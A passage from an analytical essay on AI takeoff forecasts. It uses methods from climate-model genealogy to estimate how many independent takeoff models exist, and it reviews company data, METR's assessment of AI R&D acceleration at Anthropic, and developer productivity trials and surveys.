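A better test would compare modellers who depend on the same few funders with others who have similar expertise but no connection to those funders. Academic economists come closest to such a comparison group, but several have since joined the same projects. Korinek, for example, now has positions at the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

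Pressure from funders on results would be the most serious problem, but the papers and their revision histories contain no direct evidence of it. The limited indirect evidence suggests that funders did not insist on dramatic results. While employed by Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave a 40% chance that takeoff, as he measured it, would take more than five years. Epoch AI concluded that its own data were not strong evidence for a software singularity.

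Subtler pressure would be harder to detect. A researcher might expect a funder to find urgent conclusions more interesting and so, without being asked, check a slow-takeoff result more carefully than a fast one. The revisions described below are evidence against a strong effect of this kind, but they cannot rule out a weak one.

A forecast of rapid progress could make an AI company look more valuable, but it could also invite regulation. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and outside audits of such companies. It is therefore hard to say whether any pressure from the companies would favor forecasts of faster or slower progress.

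Their influence on data is easier to trace. Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own productivity, and he thinks they probably overestimated it. If they always exaggerated uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the estimated doubling time would still be correct, but the estimated current level would be too high and the forecast start of takeoff too early. Other forecasters who used the same surveys would make the same mistake, whoever paid for their work.

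### Disagreement within the same circle

Several people inside the group are sceptics, which would be unlikely if shared employers and colleagues largely determined what people concluded. Ege Erdil co-wrote Epoch AI's measurements of progress in image recognition, its estimates of r and *GATE*, yet he and his *GATE* co-author Matthew Barnett expect a software explosion to fizzle out early. Other modellers use data Erdil helped produce to argue for acceleration, so unfamiliarity with that data doesn't explain his disagreement. Trammell, Halperin, Whitfill and Wu, who appear throughout the table of links, also co-wrote the paper with Cunningham and colleagues that found current feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration.

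In December 2025, after publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, and its median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Better modelling accounted for more of the change than new evidence did. The project broke down the five-year version of the shift roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | About 2 years |
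| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments, not only labour | About 1 year |
| Other parameters updated | About 1 year |

Part of the two-year change in the top row came from a mistake. The earlier timelines model did not account for ideas getting harder to find, so it implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The model also overestimated how much AI would help before it reached the superhuman coder level, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate.

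The takeoff forecast became slower in the same revision. A team that wanted to protect its best-known prediction, or to please supporters who found it persuasive, had good reasons not to publish any of this, so the episode is decent evidence against pressure on results. It also shows that a mistake can survive expert review for a long time.

The slower forecast was not necessarily more accurate. In their update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, which reversed part of the delay. Two of the corrections also made their AI Futures Model more like Davidson's, which already allowed for ideas getting harder to find and for research that needs computing power. These corrections made the model more realistic in those respects, but they also made its agreement with Davidson's model less informative.

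Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's. Because he distrusted the AI 2027 timelines model, he had put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave late 2028. After the rebuild, his median for the slightly less demanding Automated Coder was mid-2032. Forecasters who adjust a model's output like this can correct for some of its errors, including ones they have not identified. They can also bring forecasts based on different models closer together if they all adjust toward the same expectation.

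Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model, work in the same organisation and read much the same evidence, but in August 2026 a reader pointed out that their predictions for AI that outperforms top experts had not converged. One of the forecasters replied that the gap was causing him increasing "angst" and that the team should discuss it more. Discussion might turn up a fact or argument that one of them had missed, which would improve both forecasts. But if they only compromised on a date between their two predictions, their agreement would not be evidence that the new date was right.

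## Estimating how many independent models there are

Climate scientists began counting related models long before anyone built takeoff models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws its projections from a few dozen models run by research centres around the world. For years it mostly averaged them with equal weights, a practice known as "model democracy". Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 whose authors treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence.

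### Family trees of climate models

Few of these models were written from scratch. Pirtle and colleagues recount that new research groups commonly began with a version of another group's model, because writing a new one was slow and expensive. Some centres also submit several versions of the same model, and a copied model often gets a new name.

Researchers have traced these relationships in two ways. One was to compare the models' output, as Masson and Knutti (2011) did in *Climate model genealogy*. They measured how surface temperature or rainfall varied across space and time in each model's control simulation. They then grouped the most similar models, and then the most similar groups, until they had a tree. The tree reproduced many known relationships, such as those between successive versions of one model. In a follow-up, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most models in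 the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models.

In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) instead used publications and technical documents to work out who had copied whose code. They traced 167 models, and Kuma (2023) reported that these belonged to 12 main families.

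A family tree of models based on their results can differ from one based on their code. Two models may give similar results because they share code, or because both are close to the truth. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment with water-flow models built from interchangeable parts, in which researchers could not recover the full family tree of the code from the results alone.

### From 24 climate models to eight, or to three

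Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made what they believed was the first explicit count. They compared 24 models' simulations of the climate of 1979–1999 with observations, using 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and mapped each model's errors for each quantity. Two models' errors were correlated if, for example, both models tended to be too wet or too dry in the same places.

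The maps had a lot in common. For winter rainfall, even the least typical model's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error of all 24. Pennell and Reichler subtracted this common pattern from every map and counted how many independent models would show as much variety as what was left. One method gave about 7.5 and another about 9. When they kept the common pattern in, the first method gave only three to four. (The second method cancels most of the common pattern automatically, so its answer hardly changed.)

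The lower figure is the relevant one for takeoff models because the main worry is an error that all the models share, and subtracting that error before counting would leave it out of the estimate.

Pennell and Reichler tested whether closely related models explained the low count. Nine pairs still had clearly correlated errors after the subtraction, and both models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But removing six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%, so most of the dependence came from similarities across the whole field. A typical set of twelve models carried about three-quarters of the information in all 24, and a 25th would have added only 1% to 1.5%.

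Their count cannot be compared directly with the effective number derived earlier, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ). If every pair of models has the same correlation, their first method works out to

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ²)

Squaring ρ makes it smaller, which raises the count. With ρ at 0.5, 24 models count as 3.6 by Pennell and Reichler's formula and 1.9 by the earlier one. Pennell and Reichler's formula measures how many distinct patterns of error the models contain. The earlier one measures how accurate the models' average is, which is closer to what someone needs to know when several models agree.

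### Giving similar models less weight

Once researchers know which models are related, they can give those models less weight. Suppose three models predict 2, 2 and 5 degrees of warming, and the first two are near copies. A plain average is 3 degrees. If the two copies count as one model, the average is 3.5 degrees.

*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the more sophisticated methods and found problems with all of them. Many methods give less weight to models whose results are close together. But where good observations exist, models should all match the observations, and so each other. Some researchers therefore combine a model's distance from other models with its distance from the observations, so that two accurate models do not lose weight for agreeing.

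Weights that work on past data can also fail to predict the future. To test this, researchers pick one model, treat its output as the real climate, set the weights of the other models using its simulated past, and check whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future. In one such test, a subset of models chosen for reproducing average temperatures also predicted the future well, but a subset chosen for reproducing the temperature trend did not. Abramowitz and colleagues add that weights must pass this test but can still fail on the real climate, because a bias common to all the models makes them better at predicting one another than at predicting the real climate.

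### Whether agreement between climate models is evidence

Philosophers have been more sceptical than the scientists who averaged the models. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined arguments that when models agree on a prediction, the prediction is probably true, scientists should be significantly more confident in it, or their evidence for it is more secure. Parker found that these arguments did not work for the climate models of the time.

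Pirtle and colleagues complained that nobody had a way to judge how much agreement among models was worth, though they did not claim it was worthless. They listed six things that models might share: basic physics, parameters, simplifications, data, computer code, and the history of the groups that built them. They offered no formula for combining the six and doubted that any single measure would suit every case.

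Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies to this kind of scepticism by faulting the questions people ask rather than the models. Agreement reliably indicates confirmation only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude one another. "Takeoff will last under two years" excludes "takeoff will last over two years", but "better software could sustain an acceleration" and "better chips could sustain one" could both be true, so models that agree on the software claim are no evidence against the chip claim.

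### The "hot models"

Before the IPCC's sixth assessment, climate scientists had to decide how to treat a large group of models that conflicted with other evidence. The conflict was over climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. In the newest generation, 18% of models had a sensitivity above 5°C. A separate review of historical temperatures, evidence from the distant past and the physics of individual processes gave a 90% range of 2.2°C to 4.9°C. Studies also found that the most sensitive models reproduced past warming poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it.

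The IPCC therefore stopped weighting all models equally in its global temperature projections. It weighted them by how well they matched past warming and combined the result with the separate estimates of sensitivity. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), this lowered projected warming by 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC. Among other things, they suggested leaving out the models whose shorter-term warming fell outside the IPCC's likely range, which were about 40% of the total.

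Related climate models widened the gap in sensitivity between the new generation and the previous one, because some families of models tend to predict more warming and some models contributed several sets of results. When Kuma and colleagues gave related models less weight, the gap partly closed.

Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the decision in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Even the scientists who wanted to screen models out would keep the hot ones for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. A very fast takeoff could deserve the same treatment, since a forecaster who thinks takeoff models exaggerate its probability could still use them to plan for it.

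### What does not carry over to takeoff

Climate scientists could discount the hot models because they had observations to check them against. *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd 2010) defends climate models largely on the grounds that observations support them. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so takeoff models can't be checked in this way.

This rules out both the IPCC's method and Pennell and Reichler's, which needs known errors. Comparing the models' outputs would not help much either. A climate model produces values for dozens of quantities at thousands of places, which is enough to reveal similarities between related models. A takeoff model usually produces only one distribution of dates or speeds, and two of those can match for many reasons.

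Takeoff modellers can score their near-term forecasts, such as how much AI will speed up research next year. This would be useful, but the climate results suggest it may not identify the models that best predict takeoff. Selecting climate models based on their past trend did not improve predictions of the future trend, even though scientists have measured the climate for over a century.

The remaining option is to estimate independence from how the models were built. Takeoff models are far simpler than climate models, and their builders usually publish their equations and say where their parameters come from, so tracing what they share is easier than it was for Kuma and colleagues. It is harder to convert shared ingredients into a correlation between errors. Abramowitz and colleagues describe an encouraging result by Julien Boé, who found that climate models sharing even one major component,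 such as the ocean or the atmosphere, gave measurably closer results. The size of this effect in takeoff models is a matter of judgement.

### Scoring eight takeoff models

The estimate below is an illustration, and another person could reasonably choose different models and scores. It covers eight models: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, Forethought's software explosion model, the AI Futures Model, Chan and colleagues' calculation, Tadepalli's model, the model of linked research sectors by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, and Kwa's model for METR. Some give no takeoff interval, but all calculate how automation would speed up research, and a mistake in that calculation would affect any interval based on it.

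Each pair of models gets a score from 0 to 2 under each of four headings adapted from Pirtle and colleagues' list. A 2 means the models share most of what matters under that heading, and a 1 means they share part of it or the extent of the overlap is unclear. A shared author alone adds no points.

| Heading | Pairs that score 2 | Pairs that score 1 | Total, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
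| Data on software progress | Any two of Forethought, Chan and linked sectors | Tadepalli and Full Takeoff, with each other and with those three | 23% |
| Growth equation | Any two of Full Takeoff, Forethought, Chan and linked sectors; AI Futures with Kwa | All others | 63% |
| Assumptions about compute, automation and retraining | Any two of Forethought, Chan and Tadepalli | All others | 55% |
| Borrowed or judged parameters | AI 2027 with AI Futures; AI Futures with Kwa; Full Takeoff with Forethought | Linked sectors with Full Takeoff, Forethought and Tadepalli; Chan with Tadepalli | 18% |

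Several of these scores are debatable. The AI 2027 forecast relied mostly on judgement, but it gets a 1 for its equation because its team used a value of r to set the later acceleration. The AI Futures Model now simulates retraining, which most of the others ignore, but it gets a 1 for assumptions because it treats computing power as fairly easy to replace with labour.

Adding up the four headings gives each pair a total out of 8:

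| | AI 2027 | Forethought | AI Futures | Chan | Tadepalli | Linked sectors | Kwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full Takeoff** | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **AI 2027** | | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Forethought** | | | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **AI Futures** | | | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Chan** | | | | | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Tadepalli** | | | | | | 4 | 2 |
| **Linked sectors** | | | | | | | 2 |

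The average is 3.2. Dividing by 8 turns this into a correlation of about 0.40, on the assumption that the four headings contribute equally to the models' errors and that nothing else does. The formula for the effective number needs only this average, because the accuracy of a plain average depends on the mean correlation between pairs and not on how it is distributed among them. The eight models then count as

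8 / (1 + 7 × 0.40) ≈ 2.1

If each model's result had a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, as in the earlier examples, eight agreeing independent models would have a joint ratio of 6,561 to 1. With 2.1 effective models, the ratio would be about 10 to 1.

### Which scores matter most

The four headings probably do not contribute equally to the models' errors. The next table shows the result if one contributes 70% and the others contribute 10% each.

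| Main cause of error | ρ | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed or judged parameters | 0.27 | 2.8 |
| Data on software progress | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| All four equally | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| Assumptions | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Growth equation | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The growth equation matters most because every pair of models shares at least part of it. Borrowed parameters are easier to spot, since modellers cite their sources, but they link only a few pairs. Someone who wants to improve the estimate should therefore spend less time tracing citations and more time checking whether the equation holds when research effort multiplies very quickly.

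The scores could also be too low. If every pair scored 2 for the equation, on the grounds that all the variants extrapolate the same rule about ideas getting harder to find, ρ would be 0.49 even with the headings weighted equally, and 0.60 if every pair also scored 2 for assumptions. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 covers these cases with some margin.

| ρ | Effective number, from eight models |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 |
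| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 |

A large change in ρ therefore has a modest effect on the estimated number of independent models. If ρ is at least 0.3, the eight models count as fewer than three independent ones.

Most of the eight models add very little. The AI 2027 forecast, Kwa's model and any one of the others except the AI Futures Model count as 2.0 independent models, because each pair scores 2, which makes ρ 0.25. Adding the other five raises the number only to 2.1. Removing Forethought's model from the full set would raise it slightly, to 2.2, because that model has the most in common with the others and a plain average overweights the shared features. Forethought's model is still informative, but its weight should be less than one-eighth.

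### Grouping the models by their source of r

A simpler method is to group the models by the source of their estimate of the returns to research, and count each group once. Forethought, Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli and the linked-sector model all rely at least partly on Epoch AI's measurements of software progress. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model can go in the same group, since he also worked on Forethought's model. The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model depend on their team's judgement, about r in one case and research taste in the other. Kwa chose his own value for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

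This gives three groups, with five, two and one members. If the groups' errors were unrelated, they would count as three independent models. But a plain average of all eight models would give the Epoch-based group five-eighths of the weight, reducing the effective number to only 2.1.

The groups' errors are still correlated, however, because models in different groups share the equation and the assumptions. With a correlation of 0.25 between groups, which matches most of the scores between them, the three groups count as 2.0 independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.5. Kwa also drew on other modellers' guesses, and grouping his model with the AI Futures Project's for that reason would leave two groups, which count as between 1.3 and 2 independent models.

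Grouping by r treats models as copies if they share this one input, which exaggerates the similarity between, for example, Tadepalli's model and Forethought's. It also ignores everything else that models in different groups share. The first error lowers the estimated number of independent models and the second raises it, which may be why the result is so close to the one from the detailed scores.

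### The case for a higher count

Shared ingredients cause correlated errors only if the ingredients are wrong. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that independence between climate models is not desirable on matters the evidence has settled. Economic history gives good support to the idea that new ideas get harder to find, so a model that left this out would be more independent but probably worse. If the growth equation causes none of the models' errors, and the other three headings cause a third each, ρ falls to 0.32 and the effective number of models rises to 2.5.

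The scores also leave out errors specific to one model, such as a coding bug or a badly judged parameter. These errors lower the correlation between models by making each model less reliable, so the resulting higher count of independent models would not make their agreement better evidence overall.

A third argument would use Pennell and Reichler's formula, which gives 3.4 independent models for the same scores. This is the right measure of how varied the models are, but it overstates how much evidence their agreement provides.

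### The case for a lower count

Pennell and Reichler's results also suggest that a list of known links will miss much of the dependence between models. After they removed the common error and the most closely related models, the remaining climate models still behaved like a much smaller number of independent models. Takeoff modellers may all leave out the same bottleneck because none of them has thought of it, and a table of shared inputs can't record that. A shared flaw also limits how much evidence agreement can provide, and the effective number of models doesn't account for that limit.

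The number of models that directly address the question is also smaller than eight. Only four of the published figures give a time to superintelligence, and they come from two sources, Davidson and the AI Futures Project. Some climate scientists allow one model per research centre, a rule that Kuma and colleagues call "institutional democracy". Under that rule, the four figures would count as two models at most. Adjusting for the correlation of 0.25 between Davidson's first model and the AI 2027 forecast would reduce that to 1.6.

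The arguments for a lower count are somewhat stronger, because nobody has tested the equation and the assumptions, which are the largest items in the scores, at the speeds in question. A reasonable estimate is about two effective models, though anything from one and a half to three is defensible.

More models of the same kind would hardly change the effective number. A ninth model with average scores would raise it from 2.12 to 2.15. A ninth model that shared nothing with the others would raise it to 2.6 in a plain average, and to 3.1 if it received the extra weight warranted by its independence.

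## Evidence that does not pass through the models

Nobody has built a takeoff model that shares nothing with the other eight, but there is other evidence: records from inside AI companies, controlled trials, economic arguments for a slower transition, and forecasts by people who did not build the models. This evidence helps most when it does not depend on the equation and data the models share, but it is independent of them less often than it appears.

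### Measurements from AI companies

Public benchmarks measure what AI can do, but not how much it speeds up the companies that build it. Evidence of that has to come from the companies themselves, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out.

According to Anthropic's best-known figure, the share of its research and development that AI did under only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues also report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The two shares differ so much because people still closely directed most of the work that produced the code.

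Neither share measures how much research sped up. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%. It could also be smaller, because AI's share can rise without AI taking over any of people's work. If people did 99 units of work in both March and August, and AI did 1 unit in March and 35 in August, AI's share would rise from 1% to 26%. Research would speed up only to the extent that the additional work was useful.

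OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

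The median had been about $150 in early July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that it jumped because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If one new model can quadruple usage within weeks, a trend fitted to a few months of such data is unlikely to predict the next year well.

An agent-workday measures running time, so eight hours on a failed task count as much as eight hours on a successful one. OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to judge results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the record cannot be attributed to AI alone.

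OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

An error in the growth equation or in Epoch AI's measurements would not affect any of these company figures. They are good evidence that the feedback loop has started. But every takeoff model includes that loop, even those that often produce a slow takeoff, so its existence is only weak evidence for a fast takeoff over a slow one.

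### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The pace of progress itself is more informative, and the best measurement of it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores, headcount and training compute.

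METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The last column of the table below applies that guess to each version of the estimate.

| Version of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace from AI's contribution alone |
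|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these distributions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

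The record also depends on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that with public models alone, it could show a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

AI might not be the cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI had earlier found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated, and thought reasoning models were the likely reason. Those three measures concentrated on programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's estimate likewise covers well-specified tasks. Reasoning models explain it less well, since the first ones appeared in 2024,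 early in METR's comparison period, but better training on checkable tasks could still explain part of the change.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The case for crediting AI is harder to assess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

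Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

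METR's estimate is largely independent of the takeoff models because it compares two slopes and needs no value of r. However, it relies on an index that Epoch AI designed using the same method of comparing models across benchmarks that Chan and colleagues used to get their first doubling time, so a fault in that method could affect both estimates.

However, the models are no longer independent of METR's estimate, because Lifland and colleagues used the 1.7 in their November revision. Anyone who cites both that revision and METR's assessment as reasons to expect a fast takeoff is counting the assessment twice.

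### Why surveys and trials give different answers

METR has also measured AI's effect on individual developers. In its first controlled trial, in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster.

That result is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR's second trial, which produced the 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo weighed, probably gave too low a figure. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. A participant in the first trial had done the same. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, he explains that he held back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones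 that were hard to describe to the researchers.

Suppose a developer has ten hours of work. AI makes four of those hours go four times as fast and the other six only 1.1 times as fast, so the true speed-up is about 1.55 times. If the developer withholds those four hours of work from the trial, it will show a speed-up of only 1.1 times. As AI improves, there will be more such tasks, and a trial of this design will be able to measure less of the speed-up.

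Surveys tend to err in the other direction. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A researcher who makes three charts in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but the second and third charts may add little. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such impressions had been in the first trial.

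METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's latest staff figure comes from even less rigorous polling. In October, employees answered informal Slack polls by clicking emojis, and on average said that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast.

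Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but the resulting productivity estimate depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for METR, tried to infer researchers' productivity from a report that Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so an eightfold rise would mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast and researchers about 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a very good substitute, they would have nearly doubled their coding time, and AI would have made coding only 4.2 times as fast. Kwa concluded that productivity had more than doubled, but others at METR disagreed.

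| Source | Figure | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 0.84 times | Speed on tasks in the trial |
| METR's second trial, reported February 2026 | 1.04–1.2 | Speed on tasks that developers were willing to submit |
| METR's survey, spring 2026 | 1.4–2 | Value of work, by self-report |
| METR's survey, spring 2026 | 3 | Speed of work, by self-report |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | Productivity, by self-report |
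| Anthropic's code output, mid-2026 | 8 | Amount of code |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | Speed of own work, by self-report |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2 | Improvement in AI models |

Much of the spread reflects real differences in the date, the tools and the quantity measured. A researcher can do desk work many times as fast while the company's models improve only twice as fast, because experiments and training runs still take time. The trials and METR's assessment deserve more weight than the self-reports, and only METR's assessment measures the quantity that takeoff models predict.

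### From a speed-up to an explosion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to infer the speed-up of research labour. Better software and more training compute both improve AI capabilities. If each normally contributes half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If software normally contributes two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

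Software progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas equation, so labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the figure of 12 from the staff polls.

The match is less impressive than it looks. If computing power had two-thirds of the weight, as OpenAI's research spending suggests, labour would need the cube of the software speed-up, or 8 to 27 times. Others have disagreed just as widely about how much faster labour would have to be to double the overall pace:

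| Source | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 |
| Cotra | 4–9 at first, then about 10 |
| Anthropic, when its staff reported 4 times | About 40 |

The first, second and fourth figures come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which expresses doubt about the staff's 4x figure. METR's measurement does not depend on the growth models, but Cotra's inference from it does. Greenblatt helped with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft.

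Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The takeoff models were meant to determine whether it compounds, and a single doubling cannot settle that. Suppose one company's pace doubles and stays there, while another's doubles and then keeps doubling every year. They look the same in the first year, but progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take the first company five years and the second two and a half.

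Even holding the new pace is difficult if ideas get harder to find. In the growth equation, research effort must grow twice as fast to sustain progress that is twice as fast. If the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra growth has to come from AI. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the speed-up from AI would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to keep progress at double the old pace. If it grew more slowly, progress would slow again even as AI became more useful.

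*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is METR's most relevant finding for the future, and it is evidence against an early stall. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, and another year of acceleration might not bring full automation, let alone show what happens after it. In October, AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

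### Measuring the strength of the feedback

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., July 2026) examines what would separate a temporary speed-up from a lasting one. It divides the feedback into links that researchers could measure separately. Better AI makes research more productive, more productive research finds better algorithms faster, and better algorithms improve AI. If the links are strong enough together, each round of improvement speeds up the next.

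In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others for research without people. Anthropic and OpenAI already have feedback from AI to AI research, but this is no evidence that they will get faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and Whitfill instead ask whether the feedback could produce "self-sustaining acceleration".

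In the paper's calibration, research productivity rises 9% per point on Epoch AI's index, short of the 15% needed. At the rate the AI Futures Project assumed in August, a year's progress is about 15 points. That would make research 3.6 times as productive at 9% per point, and 8.1 times as productive at 15%.

Cunningham and Whitfill consider the calibration very loose. They are least sure how much the discovery of algorithms would speed up as AI becomes more capable, and the trials and surveys above show why. They list several reasons an acceleration might not last: shortages of data, of computing power for training or running models, or of experiments, and gains in AI ability that help with only some parts of research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is a weaker claim than predicting one.

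The paper includes a "wish list" of data for AI companies to publish. Chan and colleagues cite it and ask in particular for a breakdown of research spending into people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI that does research. With only a combined figure for computing power, nobody can tell whether a company is buying more AI labour or more of the experiments that labour needs.

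Such data would be new evidence. The paper itself is less independent, because it builds on Jones's equation and four of its nine authors also worked on other models or estimates.

### The case for a slower takeoff

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), argue that AI will raise economic growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, rather than by automating research. They think a researcher's job needs such a wide range of abilities that AI able to do all of it would already be doing many other jobs. If they are right, takeoff would not start suddenly in a laboratory while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. Growth could still become extremely fast, but it would depend on building chips and machines as well as on better software.

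Erdil and Barnett co-wrote *GATE*, whereas Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have fewer ties to takeoff modelling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors.

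This argument is strong when applied to the economy but weaker when applied to AI companies. OpenAI's researchers quadrupled their use of AI in less than two months without needing a new factory. The argument applies more strongly to the end of takeoff, because AI may be able to learn some superhuman skills only from results in the outside world. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can test a change to software quickly, while feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive.

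Economists have a more general objection, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. When every task is essential, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do nine days' worth of the work. If AI does that part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 1.09 days. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes one day, only about two hours less.

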